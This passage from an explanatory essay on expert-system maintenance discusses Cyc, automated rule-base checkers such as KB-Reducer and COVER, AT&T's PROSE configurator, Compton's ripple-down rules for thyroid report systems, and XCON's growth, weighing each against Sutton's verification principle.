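GlaxoSmithKline, Goldman Sachs and several US government agencies were customers too. The company stayed in business for decades, and Liu accepts that it was financially stable but sees no evidence that common sense gave Cyc an advantage over its competitors. The known commercial uses relied on standard methods for expert systems and for combining databases. Outsiders found it hard to judge whether common sense helped. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two researchers sympathetic to using explicit knowledge in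 AI, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained and could do, although Cycorp had taken part in Project Halo and in tests for DARPA, the US defence research agency.

Marcus later joined Lenat in defending the approach. Their 2023 paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, lists 16 abilities that they thought a trustworthy system should have, such as explaining its conclusions, weighing arguments for and against, and keeping track of context. They argued that language models were weak in many of these and that Cyc had gone further. They wanted to combine the two rather than replace language models with Cyc. A language model could suggest new assertions for Cyc, and Cyc could catch the model's false statements.

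They also reported that Cyc's builders had turned off its most general reasoning program because the system ran faster without it. More than 1,000 specialised programs did the reasoning instead. By 1995, Lenat had accepted that Cyc would not find every conclusion that followed from its knowledge. This was sensible for a system that had to answer questions in a reasonable time, but it means that Cyc could contain a contradiction without ever detecting it.

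### Size and reliability

Cyc is too large for any one person to read. At ten seconds per assertion, reading 30 million assertions would take more than 40 years of full-time work. Cyc would be a counterexample to Sutton's claim if he had meant only that people cannot assemble a knowledge base larger than they can read.

But his principle was about knowledge that a system can "create and maintain", and a database can store a false statement as easily as a true one. Cyc would be a counterexample only if it stayed accurate as it grew. To check this, we would need its error rate at several sizes, on questions its builders had not chosen, and the published record does not include these figures. Their absence also weakens Lenat's case, since he needs to show that Cyc became less brittle as its knowledge grew.

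The figures for effort are a little more informative. Between 1995 and Liu's final count, the number of assertions grew about 30-fold and the total work about 20-fold. If the work had grown in proportion to the number of pairs of assertions, it would have grown about 900-fold. Perhaps microtheories kept most interactions local, as Lenat hoped, or perhaps many faults remained but added no work because nobody looked for them.

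In 2025 Vinay Chaudhri and colleagues, in *A Community-Driven Vision for a New Knowledge Resource for AI*, proposed another attempt at a general knowledge base, as a shared resource instead of one company's product. It would consist of modules for practical applications, and contributors would follow common conventions. Users of a module would have a reason to notice and report its errors, and outsiders could inspect it, as they seldom could with Cyc. But contributors would still have to agree on what their terms mean, the difficulty Sutton raised about large teams in 2001.

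## The engineers' view: better structure and automatic checks

Sutton thought hand-written rules lacked a way to test themselves, and Lenat thought they lacked common sense. Many engineers who worked on expert systems saw a more ordinary problem, which was that early rule languages gave them much less help with mistakes than ordinary programming languages did. Every large program contains mistakes, and programmers limit the damage by dividing the program into parts and running tools that find mistakes before anyone uses it. A compiler, for example, may reject a program that tries to multiply a price by a name. But if an engineer misspelled "professor" in the conclusion of a rule, an early expert system would run as before, and no other rule could use the result.

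If this is why expert systems were brittle, the remedies are better tools and a clearer structure. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) describes a process in which a tool searches the rules for signs of error each time engineers write or revise them. The engineers correct what it finds before testing the system on cases. The search does not replace these tests, but it can help engineers remove many errors.

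### Four kinds of anomaly

The survey calls these signs *anomalies* and sorts them into four kinds. The examples below come from the survey and from *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a review by Preece, who co-wrote the survey. An arrow stands for IF-THEN.

| Anomaly | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Removing a rule would never change the system's final conclusions | Professor → has a doctorate; has a doctorate → graduate; professor → graduate. The last rule adds nothing. |
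| Ambivalence | Some possible set of inputs leads to conclusions that cannot hold together | Teaching assistant → staff; teaching assistant and enrolled → student. An enrolled teaching assistant is both staff and student, which the university does not allow. |
| Circularity | A chain of rules leads back to where it began | Has a degree → graduate; graduate → has a degree. |
| Deficiency | Some possible set of inputs leads to no final conclusion | Small → low cost; large → high cost. No rule covers medium. |

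An anomaly is not necessarily an error, so someone who knows the subject has to judge each one. The rule that professors are graduates may be a deliberate shortcut to make the system faster. Engineers still benefit from knowing about it, because if they later change the other two rules, they may have to change this one too. Or the rule may have lost a condition, in which case the fault is missing knowledge and deleting the rule would make things worse.

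Experts also have to declare which combinations they consider impossible, such as being both staff and student. A program can recognise only direct opposites by itself, such as "student" and "not student". Experts can add the declarations gradually, since a round of checking often shows which ones are missing.

Deficiency comes closest to the failure that worried McCarthy and Lenat, a case nobody foresaw. But a checker can look for gaps only among the inputs the builders have listed, and a bad answer does not count as a gap. MYCIN's advice on cholera would have passed such a check, because MYCIN did recommend a treatment.

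### Comparing rules in pairs

In 1982 a group at Stanford wrote what most people in the field regard as the first checker of this kind. It was for ONCOCIN, an expert system that planned cancer treatment, and it worked roughly as follows:

1. Group together the rules that set the same item, such as a person's status at a university, in the same situation.
2. Write each group as a table, with a row for each rule and a column for each condition.
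3. Compare every pair of rows. Suppose one rule's conditions include all of the other's. If the two rules reach the same conclusion, the more specific one is redundant. If they reach different conclusions, they conflict.
4. List every combination of values that the conditions could take, and report any that no row covers.

For example, one rule might give the status "student" to any enrolled member of the university, while another gives the status "undergraduate" to any enrolled member without a first degree. The second rule's conditions include the first's, so step 3 reports a conflict.

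A set of 1,000 rules has 499,500 pairs, which is too many for a person to check but manageable for a computer. Splitting the rules into groups reduces the number of pairs to check, much as microtheories did for Cyc. Searching for missing rules takes far more computation. One rule base that Preece and colleagues describe had 144 rules and 49 items that could each take three values, so step 4 would have had to list 3⁴⁹ combinations, or about 2.4 × 10²³.

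CHECK, a program that Lockheed developed in the mid-1980s, made similar comparisons. It also recorded every case where the conclusion of one rule appeared among the conditions of another, so it could find loops. But neither program would have reported the redundant rule that professors are graduates. That rule has the same conclusion as the rule that people with doctorates are graduates, but different conditions. The redundancy appears only when one follows the chain from professor to doctorate to graduate.

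### Following whole chains

KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, follows these chains. Take three rules adapted from the survey:

- University member and enrolled → student
- Student and no first degree → undergraduate
- University member and teaches → staff

Suppose experts have declared that nobody can be both an undergraduate and staff. Comparing the rules in pairs reveals nothing, since no rule's conditions include all of another's. KB-Reducer would proceed like this:

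1. Sort the rules into levels. The rules for "student" and "staff" use only inputs, so they come first. The rule for "undergraduate" needs the conclusion "student", so it comes later. Rules that form a loop can't be sorted in this way, which is how the program detects circularity.
2. Trace each conclusion back to the inputs that lead to it. "Undergraduate" requires a member who is enrolled and has no first degree. "Staff" requires a member who teaches.
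3. Combine the inputs for the two incompatible conclusions. The result is a member who is enrolled, has no first degree and teaches. Unless experts have declared that no such person can exist, the program reports a possible contradiction.

The program also uses these sets of inputs to find redundant rules. A rule may be unnecessary if other rules already supply every set it contributes.

But the number of chains can grow exponentially with their length. If three rules can establish each conclusion, and each rule depends on one earlier conclusion, chains of four rules give 3⁴ = 81 routes to a final conclusion, and chains of ten give 59,049. In the worst case, a conclusion might require each input to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so *n* inputs allow 3ⁿ combinations of conditions, or about 847 billion for 25 inputs.

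Ginsberg argued that real systems would rarely come near this limit, because someone would have to write rules that distinguished all these possibilities. KB-Reducer took ten hours of computing to check a base of 570 rules, and generated 35,000 sets of inputs. This was acceptable for an overnight check, and after a change the program should need to redo only the affected part.

COVER, a later tool from Preece's group at Concordia University in Montreal, let engineers choose how deeply to check. They could run the quick checks after adding a few rules and save the full search for major revisions. COVER also reduced the computation needed to look for missing rules by trying small combinations first, and only combinations of items that existing rules connected. For the base with 144 rules, this reduced the 2.4 × 10²³ combinations to about 11,000. Because of this restriction, COVER may not detect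 that a rule is missing if it would connect two items the engineers never realised were related.

### What the checkers found

In *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, Preece and Shinghal report running COVER on five systems that the builders had already tested and delivered to users. Three were in operational use. *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies 1999) gives counts for three types of anomaly, taken from an earlier report of this work. The table shows how many of the reported anomalies were real errors in four of the systems. Menzies does not give separate counts of anomalies and errors for the fifth, a fault-diagnosis system at Bell Canada.

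| System | Size | Redundant rules | Missing rules | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, fault diagnosis | 105 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3M, product selection | 150 | 5 of 5 | 16 of 16 | 0 |
| Concordia, neurological diagnosis | 190 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UK health service, care planning | 350 | 4 of 9 | 17 of 59 | 20 of 24 |

Menzies labels the sizes as numbers of "literals", meaning single conditions or conclusions, but they are probably numbers of rules, since another source describes the NASA system as having 100 rules. In total, 62 of the 113 anomalies were real errors. All of the anomalies reported in 3M's system were real errors, but more than half of those in the health service's system were false alarms.

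Some of the errors were slips. A NASA rule for diagnosing faults in an astronaut's manoeuvring unit required one part to be off and another to be on, a combination that the engineers had specified to COVER as impossible. The first condition should have been "on", and the rule could never apply until someone corrected it.

Others were true interactions between rules. In the health service's system, one rule set "going home" to "no" for any homeless patient. A second rule marked every category of home assessment as "irrelevant" for them. Each rule seems reasonable, but "going home" was one of those categories, so the system gave it two incompatible values for a homeless patient.

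COVER raised many false alarms because it ignored the order in which a system applied its rules. At Bell Canada, one rule applied when four warning lamps were lit and another when three of the same lamps were lit. COVER reported the four-lamp rule as redundant, but that rule came earlier in the list, so the system always tried it first. Preece and Shinghal still saw a risk, because nothing in either rule showed that it depended on the order. The engineers could have added "and the fourth lamp is not lit" to the three-lamp rule, but they left it alone because the extra conditions would have made the rules more complicated.

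The simplest checks, such as those for conclusions that no rule uses or conditions that nothing can satisfy, took seconds. Following every chain took hours for the Bell Canada system. The amount of computation depended mainly on the length of the chains and the number of conditions, and the chains in all five systems were short enough to keep it far below the worst case. The simplest checks were also the most useful, because they found many anomalies that usually turned out to be errors. According to Preece, a later version of KB-Reducer found faults in the seven systems that Boeing checked with it and never reached the worst case, but it still needed a great deal of computation.

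Results from finished systems don't show how many errors the checkers missed, so researchers have to plant errors to measure this. In *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet planted about 25 errors in each of three versions of a 207-rule system for managing satellite batteries. In every version, a consistency checker led them to more than 35% of the errors, a simple checker for missing knowledge to more than 27%, and automatically generated test cases to at least 31%. Together the three methods found at least 61% of the errors in each version and just over 70% overall.

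The methods worked best in combination because they tended to find different errors. But neither checker could detect a wrong number in a formula, and the test cases were not designed to test the numerical limits in the rules. Analysing the results took about two hours per version for consistency checking, half a day for missing knowledge and two days for the test cases. The analysis would probably take longer in ordinary use, because the researchers could dismiss false alarms by comparing each faulty version with a correct one, while an engineer would normally have to ask an expert.

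An earlier experiment at the University of Minnesota gave a less favourable result. The researchers planted errors in a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing. Their checker performed poorly, while manual testing worked well. But the checker compared rules only in pairs, and the system was small enough to test exhaustively, which is rarely possible with a large one.

### PROSE

Checkers look for faults in rules people have already written. A more ambitious remedy is to design the language so that contradictions are easier to find. AT&T did this with PROSE, a program for configuring telephone equipment that processed its first order in August 1990. PROSE did the same kind of work as XCON, which Digital restructured with a method called RIME. At Digital, 40 to 50% of the product knowledge changed each year, and some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast.

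In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues explain that PROSE kept its product knowledge separate from the programs that searched for a configuration and dealt with users. This knowledge made up only 15% of the code for the first product. It consisted of equipment descriptions written in a language called C-Classic, with simple rules attached. C-Classic sorted every description under more general ones and inferred what followed from it. It also reported contradictions within a description, often as soon as an engineer loaded the knowledge base.

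To keep this manageable, the designers left out "or" and "not". A statement of the form "A or B" leaves two possibilities to examine, and ten such statements leave 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Full use of "not" would bring the problem back, because "A or B" means the same as "not (not A and not B)". This limited what engineers could express, but Wright and colleagues had no major problems describing AT&T's products with the help of a few tests written in an ordinary programming language.

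One of their examples is a shelf with seven slots, which circuit packs and monitoring packs have to share. Two rules apply to it:

- circuit packs ≤ 7 − monitoring packs
- circuit packs = (lines ÷ 28) − common packs

Suppose a customer wants 196 lines, with one common pack and two monitoring packs. The second rule requires 196 ÷ 28 − 1 = 6 circuit packs, but the first allows only five. PROSE would report the conflict and let the user decide what to change.

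The developers compared this to a programming language that rejects data of the wrong type, and said it gave them confidence to make changes quickly. When AT&T substantially revised the first product, they changed only the knowledge base, and the sales, engineering and customer-service programs all used the new version at once. This is good evidence that the separation worked for one large change. But the claim that PROSE was easier to maintain comes from its own developers, who published no counts of errors or maintenance hours. They could also draw on compatibility rules that AT&T's product experts already wrote down, an advantage a medical team would lack.

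### Would a checker catch the clash over slot 5?

For the cabinet with five slots, an engineer working in the style of PROSE could write:

disks + tape drives + extra power supplies ≤ 5

The order for four disks and a tape drive needs 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 places, so the system would report a contradiction instead of halting as though it had succeeded. The sequence of the rules would no longer matter. But PROSE applies its own shelf limit only when it knows how many monitoring packs an order contains, so a similar rule for the cabinet would probably reveal the problem only when a customer placed the order, not when the engineer added the rule for tape drives.

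The checkers would have more trouble with the original four rules. None of the rules is redundant, and they form no loop. A search for missing rules would find nothing if it tested only whether every order produced some configuration. Checking for ambivalence looks more promising, because an engineer could declare that one slot cannot hold two parts. However, programs such as KB-Reducer treat a fact as permanent once it is true, but "slot 1 is free" becomes false as soon as a disk goes in. A checker that ignored this would assign every disk and the second power supply to slot 1. It would then report a clash for every order with two disks and miss the real clash over slot 5.

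Preece accepts that anomaly detection is not very effective for languages like OPS5, in which rules carry out actions and their order matters. For these systems, researchers adapted methods from ordinary software for proving that no permitted sequence of actions can break a stated condition. Given the condition "when the system halts, every part has a place", such a method would reveal the fault in the cabinet rules. But apart from one project at IBM, researchers had succeeded only with toy problems such as noughts and crosses, and even those took a great deal of work.

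Each method that would work needs someone to state something the four rules don't, either how many parts fit in the cabinet or that every part must have a place. A computer can then do the checking. This answers part of Sutton's objection, because people would not need to foresee every combination of disks and tape drives, though they would still need to foresee the general kinds of failure.

### Who maintains the checks?

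The added statement may be wrong. If the cabinet has six slots and an engineer types "5", the rules will still be consistent, but the system will reject orders that fit. Anomaly detectors cannot detect this error because they have no access to the real world. A person has to notice it, or the system needs feedback from the factory.

Menzies calls the general difficulty the *recursive maintenance problem*. Engineers maintain a knowledge base with a second body of knowledge, which includes the desired answers to test cases, standards for judging quality and methods for repairing faults. This second body also goes out of date. If engineers need a third to maintain it, they may need a fourth to maintain the third, and so on. Menzies found systems that could collect and apply knowledge about quality or repairs, but listed none that could find or correct faults in that knowledge.

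Information about which combinations are inconsistent can be hard to collect. For the satellite batteries, Preece and colleagues had records of two interviews with experts, each about four hours long. The interviews yielded little of it, partly because the experts could no longer remember the details. As a result, the researchers did not use all the functions of their consistency checker.

In practice, the regress can end. The rule "Every part must have a place" can remain true through hundreds of changes to a product range, and one engineer can check it quickly, whereas a library of correct configurations would need revision whenever the products changed. Automatic checks therefore reduce upkeep most where a few stable statements constrain many changing rules. Physical equipment has many such constraints. Experts may find them harder to state in medicine, because an unusual combination of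 symptoms may be rare but still possible.

A language model might help by suggesting constraints or flagging rules that look false, since it has learned a great deal about the world from text. Its value would depend on its error rates. If 100 rules in a base of 10,000 were faulty, a model that caught 90% of the faulty rules but also flagged 5% of the sound ones would flag 90 faulty rules and 495 sound ones. About 85% of its warnings would be false alarms, and ten faulty rules would go undetected.

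Measuring such rates requires a collection of knowledge whose faults are already known. Senaratne, Christen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxonomy of Anomaly Types in Knowledge Graphs* that *knowledge graphs*, which store facts as links between things, often lack reliable labels showing which entries are anomalous. They still expect to send some anomalies to experts for correction.

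## Compton's view: expert knowledge holds only in context, so correct it case by case

Checkers and constraint languages help only if experts can state what they know in a form that stays true. Paul Compton, an Australian researcher who had worked on a medical expert system, came to doubt that they can. He thought an expert who offers a rule is giving a reason for one conclusion about one case, and that the rule often fails when an engineer stores it as a general truth. He proposed leaving old rules alone and correcting a system one case at a time, while people were using it.

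### A rule base that kept growing

The system was GARVAN-ES1, from the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney. It read thyroid test results and added a comment to the laboratory's report to help the patient's general practitioner. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, describes it as one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use. Its engineers maintained it from 1984 until at least 1989.

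In *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, Menzies (1996) writes that there was always another major error or significant addition, even though the laboratory equipment that produced the results did not change during the project. Rules that began as simple, separate units became long and confusing.

*Thyroid Hormone Rules* (1989) appears to record a later state of GARVAN-ES1's rules. The file does not name the system, but its numbered diagnoses run up to 60, and *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, by Compton, Preston and colleagues, gives the same number of classes for GARVAN-ES1's data.

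Rule 22310 adds the comment that a high level of thyroid hormone is consistent with thyrotoxicosis, an excess of the hormone in the body. The obvious first version would be "IF the hormone level is high, THEN add the comment". By 1989 the rule had four alternative sets of conditions. Their terms include T3, one of the thyroid's hormones, and TSH, the pituitary hormone that stimulates the thyroid to produce more.

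- The level is well above normal, there is no TSH result, T3 is slightly low or has no result, and the doctor's notes mention no thyroid disease or treatment.
- The level is high, perhaps only slightly, there is no T3 result, and the notes mention an overactive thyroid or drugs for it.
- The level is clearly high, TSH is low and there is no T3 result.
- The level is high or borderline, TSH is low and there is no T3 result.

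All four sets exclude patients who take or may take thyroxine (the hormone in tablet form), and those whose notes mention thyroid surgery or certain tumours. The last condition is that two further results are not both low. To follow all this, a reader has to look up 12 intermediate facts that other rules establish. The third set adds nothing to the fourth unless the patient has results for two alternative measures of free hormone.

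The file keeps no earlier versions, so the order of the edits is lost. At least one of the conditions is unnecessary. Rule 22310 excludes patients with these tumours, but rule 3100 already marks them all as possibly taking thyroxine, which is enough to exclude them. The neighbouring rule 22300 gives a milder comment under conditions much like the first set, and it excludes these patients only because of rule 3100. Anyone who read rule 22300 alone would think it applied to these patients.

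Other rules also look patched. Three of the rules that search the doctor's notes make an exception for phrases such as "not hypothyroid". The pregnancy rule has no such exception, so the note "not pregnant" would apparently make the system treat the patient as pregnant. Five rules carry the remark "possibly wrong see ken".

A checker like those Preece and his colleagues built could have found one slip in the file, a condition that requires the same test to be both missing and normal. The slip is harmless because another rule covers the patients it was probably meant for. The checker could not have settled the five questions for Ken.

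### Reasons made to fit the case

Compton and Jansen (1990), in *A philosophical basis for knowledge acquisition*, argued that people make up knowledge as the occasion demands rather than retrieve it from a store. In a paper on maintaining GARVAN-ES1, they wrote that experts never report how they reach a decision, but instead justify why it is correct. The justification varies with the context. It is accurate and adequate in the context where the expert gives it, but problems arise when an engineer takes it out of that context.

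A pathologist who diagnoses an overactive thyroid will justify the diagnosis differently depending on what her colleague doubts. If he thought the hormone level was normal, she will say "Because it's high". If he suspected that the patient was taking thyroxine tablets, she will say "Because the patient isn't on thyroxine". Both answers are true, but if an engineer turns only the first into a rule, the rule will misdiagnose patients whose hormone level is high because they take the tablets.

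One of the thyroid rules marks a patient as pregnant if she is of childbearing age and her sample came from a source with the code STMW. STMW was presumably a maternity hospital. A reader who didn't know where the laboratory's samples came from would find the rule absurd and could not judge whether it was right.

Others had reached related conclusions. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human knowledge depends so much on context that symbolic descriptions cannot reproduce it. The sociologist Harry Collins found in the 1970s that laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser succeeded only after contact with people who had built one, because written instructions left out things the builders did not know they knew. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who did fieldwork among knowledge engineers, observed that they treated knowledge as something to extract from an expert's head and overlooked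 much of what people know through working together. Compton's conclusion was milder than Dreyfus's, because he thought rules could work if each one stayed attached to the context that produced it.

William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, explained differently why rules are hard to judge in isolation. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, he found that MYCIN's rules rested on models of disease and strategies of diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the program. He thought that writing these down would make the system easier to understand and modify. On this view, the engineers of GARVAN-ES1 had recorded too little. Compton's view implies that the deeper explanations would also need correcting, because experts would still be producing them to justify a conclusion in a particular context.

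Menzies reports an experiment by Mildred Shaw in which geologists built knowledge bases about the same subject and reviewed them twelve weeks later. One geologist understood only three-fifths of her own knowledge base. She understood 31.2% of a colleague's and agreed with 8.3% of it. Compton would predict this result, but the evidence does not settle whether he is right, because some of the failure to understand may have been ordinary forgetting or trouble with the notation.

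The growth of GARVAN-ES1 is weaker evidence for Compton's view than it seems. Its size over time fits both a straight line, which would mean that growth never slows, and a curve that gradually flattens. The system went out of service before there were enough data to choose between them. Steady growth could also be explained more simply by rare cases that kept turning up. Menzies describes a study by Jason Catlett in which a machine-learning program built decision trees from either all the available examples or a random half. The full set gave trees that were on average 53% larger, but the error fell by only 0.97%. The trees grew with more examples even though no expert was making up justifications. The rewriting of old rules supports Compton's view better than the addition of new ones does.

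There is also some evidence that knowledge can be reused in new contexts. A group led by David Marques built nine expert systems from a library of 13 general procedures, such as "schedule" and "compare". Development took 1 to 17 days with the library, compared with 63 to 250 days without it. Menzies objects that the study did not properly control what the developers produced. Also, the procedures were methods for handling knowledge, while Compton's complaint was mainly about the knowledge itself.

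### Correcting a rule without touching it

Compton's method is called *ripple-down rules*. It asks experts for the thing he thought they did well, which is to justify a conclusion about a case in front of them. A correction goes as follows:

1. The system gives a conclusion about a new case, and an expert reads it. If it is right, nothing changes.
2. If it is wrong, the system finds the rule that gave it. With that rule it has kept the *cornerstone case*, the earlier case that prompted someone to write the rule.
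3. The system lists the differences between the new case and the cornerstone case.
4. The expert enters the right conclusion and picks one or more differences that justify it.
5. The system turns these into a new rule, attaches it to the old one as an exception, and keeps the new case as its cornerstone.

The old rule stays unchanged. A knowledge engineer helps at the start by deciding what facts a case will contain and how to prepare the data. After that, the expert can usually work alone.

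A made-up thyroid system starts with only a default answer, "no comment". Three patients come in, all with high TSH, which usually means the body has too little thyroid hormone.

| Case | T4 (thyroxine level) | Thyroxine tablets | Age | System's comment | Expert's comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | None | 62 | No comment | Underactive thyroid |
| 2 | Low | For two years | 45 | Underactive thyroid | Dose too low |
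| 3 | Normal | For one week | 45 | Dose too low | Too early to judge the dose |

For case 1 there is no earlier case to compare, so the expert can choose any of its features. She picks the high TSH, which gives rule 1. For case 2 the system compares the patient with case 1 and lists two differences, the tablets and the age. She picks the tablets. For case 3 it compares the patient with case 2 and lists the T4 level and the length of treatment. She picks the length of treatment, because TSH takes weeks to respond to a new dose. The rules now look like this:

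- **Default:** no comment.
  - **Rule 1:** IF TSH is high, THEN underactive thyroid.
    - **Rule 2:** except IF the patient takes thyroxine, THEN dose too low.
      - **Rule 3:** except IF treatment began less than six weeks ago, THEN too early to judge the dose.

The system works down through the rules and gives the conclusion of the last rule that holds. Case 1 satisfies rule 1 but fails rule 2, so it never reaches rule 3 and its conclusion stays the same. Case 2 reaches rule 3 but fails it, because the expert had to choose a condition for that rule that was not true of case 2.

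The same reasoning works for a rule base of any size. A new exception can affect only cases that used to end at the rule above it. Exactly one cornerstone case ends there, the one that prompted that rule, and the expert has to choose conditions that exclude it. All the other cornerstone cases end elsewhere, so their answers cannot change. The system does not need to rerun them, and the expert does not need to know that the other rules exist.

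But the guarantee covers only the cornerstone cases, so an expert can still write a rule that generalises badly. In case 2 the expert could have picked the age instead of the tablets, giving the rule "except IF the patient is under 50, THEN dose too low". Cases 1 and 2 would still get the right answers. But the next 40-year-old with an underactive thyroid and no tablets would get a comment about a dose he has never taken, and somebody would have to notice the error before it could be corrected.

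### PEIRS

GARVAN-ES1's successor, PEIRS, was the first system built with ripple-down rules to enter routine use. It interpreted reports from the pathology laboratory of St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. Compton and colleagues write that experts built it without help from a knowledge engineer while the laboratory was already using it. Menzies reports that it covered about 20% of human biochemistry and that 99% of its diagnoses were accurate. He also mentions a system of 2,000 ripple-down rules that needed a few minutes of maintenance a day. The users of PEIRS budgeted permanently for maintenance because they expected an expert to review its diagnoses and change some of its knowledge every day.

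A few minutes a day is very little for a base of that size, if the figure is right. But the accuracy figure comes from Compton's own group, and Menzies, who reports it, worked in the same department and wrote papers with him. It also presumably measures agreement with experts rather than patient outcomes. Richards, another of Compton's co-authors, writes that the method succeeded commercially when many of its rivals from the 1980s and 1990s did not. She credits the way it lets experts add knowledge as a small extension of their normal work. Sales are some evidence that laboratories found the method worth using, but they don't show how many errors went uncaught.

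Compton and his colleagues tested whether adding rules in the order in which errors turn up produces a sprawling rule base. They used simulated experts, which are programs that look up the right answer in another expert system for the same subject and use that system's rules to pick from the list of differences. The resulting bases were at least as compact and accurate as those that a machine-learning program produced directly from the cases.

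If a system is right 99% of the time and a laboratory uses it to issue 1,000 reports a day, ten will be wrong, and an expert who wants to catch them all has to read all 1,000. Compton and colleagues tried to reduce this work with a feature they called *prudence*. For each sequence of rules, the system records the values that have appeared in every field of a case, or their range if they are numbers. When a new case falls outside that record, the system flags the conclusion for an expert to check.

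In the first trial, researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical expert system by hand, and the system warned them about every error it made. It also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40% of cases, so an expert would still have had a lot to read, but far less than everything. In larger trials with simulated experts, the warnings caught many errors but not all.

The method checks each field separately, which explains some of the misses. Suppose a sequence of rules has handled a 30-year-old with low TSH and an 80-year-old with normal TSH. An 80-year-old with low TSH then triggers no warning, because that age and that result have both occurred before, though never together. Recording every combination would catch such cases, but almost every patient would then be new in some way.

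Compton and his colleagues proposed prudence, in which a system warns when a case looks unfamiliar, as an alternative to filling every gap in advance. They thought Cyc's common sense might stop a system from diagnosing pregnancy in a man, but systems also make stupid mistakes within their own subject. A checker that lists missing combinations does not help much either, because most of the combinations never occur and experts start to speculate when asked about patients they have never seen. They considered it enough to have rules for the cases that do occur, along with these warnings.

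### What is left of the limit on size

People still have to monitor a system built with ripple-down rules, but, contrary to Sutton's argument, nobody has to understand all of it. To correct it, an expert reads one case, one wrong conclusion and a list of differences, which is no more work with 20,000 rules than with 200.

This removes the step in Sutton's argument that depends on interactions. The work now grows with the number of corrections and the time spent reading reports, rather than with the number of pairs of rules. Reading time depends on how many patients the laboratory serves, not on how many rules it has. Most of the monitoring is free for a laboratory that already pays pathologists to sign its reports, but not for one that wants to issue reports without anyone reading them.

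Menzies also says the method avoids the recursive maintenance problem, in which the knowledge used for checking must itself be checked. The only repair knowledge in the system is the procedure for listing differences, which is simple enough to test by hand.

None of this satisfies Sutton's Verification Principle, because a person still decides what the right answer is. If the pathologist is wrong about short courses of thyroxine, the system will be wrong too, and it cannot use what later happens to the patient to detect the error. In the pure form of the method, later rules cannot correct the mistake either, because they may not change the answer to a cornerstone case.

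### Repetition, changing terms and tasks with many steps

An exception applies only below the rule it corrects. Suppose the thyroid system also has a branch for patients with low TSH who take thyroxine, with the comment "dose too high". If they started thyroxine last week, it is too early to judge their dose too, but rule 3, which handles this, belongs to the other branch. The expert will have to write the rule again, probably after another wrong report. If the laboratory later raises the limit from six weeks to eight, she will have to change it in both places.

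A later version, *multiple classification* ripple-down rules, reduces the repetition by letting a case reach several conclusions through separate rules. Richards compares the two versions on five animals. If the expert first names each animal and later adds its type, such as mammal or amphibian, the original version ends up with ten rules and the later one with eight. If the expert includes both from the start, the original needs five rules and the later one six, so which version is smaller depends on when the expert adds the type.

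A new rule in the later version could apply to any case, so it has to exclude every cornerstone case that should not get the new conclusion. The expert usually doesn't have to check the whole base to achieve this. The system shows the expert one conflicting case at a time and prompts for another condition, and Compton and colleagues found that the rule was usually precise enough after two or three rounds.

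Ripple-down rules also depend on the definitions of their terms staying the same. In the 1989 thyroid file, TSH counts as high above 6. If the laboratory lowered the limit to 4, a cornerstone patient with a result of 5 would change from normal to high and might follow a different path through the rules, even though no rule had changed. Menzies points out that the method does not maintain such definitions. He proposed keeping the old definitions for the old rules and using new ones only in rules written afterwards. This protects the earlier answers, but "high" can then mean different things in different rules.

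He adds that the method cannot recognise or resolve disagreements between experts. If one pathologist thinks a comment is wrong and another thinks it is right, each can add an exception to the other's exception as new patients arrive, and the system will accept both. The structure keeps their corrections from damaging the cornerstone cases, but it does not alert either pathologist to the disagreement.

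The most serious restriction on case-by-case correction is the kind of task it suits. Menzies imagines a student taxi driver who learns from corrections. She picks up many tricks for getting from Sydney to Canberra through particular streets, but she may never learn the general method of opening a map, finding both places and working out the shortest route, because each correction deals only with a detail of one journey.

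Systems that build something have a further problem, because their decisions can change the facts that later rules use. A diagnosis does not change the patient's test results, so a diagnostic system can go through its rules once and stop. In the computer cabinet with five slots, however, each part that goes in leaves fewer slots for the rest. If an exception changes where one part goes, an order that the system used to get right may now take a different path through the rules.

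Compton and colleagues suggested keeping a copy of the half-finished order with each rule that had acted on it, so that a new rule would also have to leave these intermediate stages unchanged. They were still testing whether this would work. When researchers used ripple-down rules to configure equipment for ion chromatography, a technique for separating chemicals, they needed an extra layer of control on top of the rules. According to Menzies, they could not maintain that layer with ripple-down rules.

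## Does upkeep outgrow the people who do it?

XCON, Digital's program for configuring computers, grew to about 25 times its original size while Digital's factories depended on it. If Sutton was right that an expert system's size is limited to what people can monitor, XCON should have stopped growing or become unreliable once nobody could follow all of it.

### From 250 rules to 6,200

Digital let its customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. For each order, someone had to work out what was missing and where every part should go. Digital had tried and failed several times to automate this with conventional programs. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott recounts how he built a rule-based program for the task, called R1, at Carnegie Mellon University. The prototype he showed Digital in April 1979 had about 250 rules and could configure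 simple orders.

McDermott (1980) guessed that his program, R1, had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had about 750 rules. The experts had assured him that they had told him everything relevant, but when they saw the program's output, they asked how it could have done that and then explained conditions they had never mentioned. McDermott thought they stored their knowledge in a way that made such conditions hard to recall on demand. Compton concluded something similar from GARVAN-ES1. The repair was often to copy the faulty rule and add a condition to the copy. The rule language selected the more specific of two matching rules, so the copy handled the special case and the original handled the rest.

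In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues rewrote XCON in about four person-months, reducing it to about 500 rules. They dropped some rules because a newer version of the language made them unnecessary, and about 100 because they tested for something that never needed testing. They eliminated another 150 or so by removing redundancy and finding simpler or more general ways to do the same work. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to leave a rule base convoluted and hard for people to read. He expected XCON to need rewriting again.

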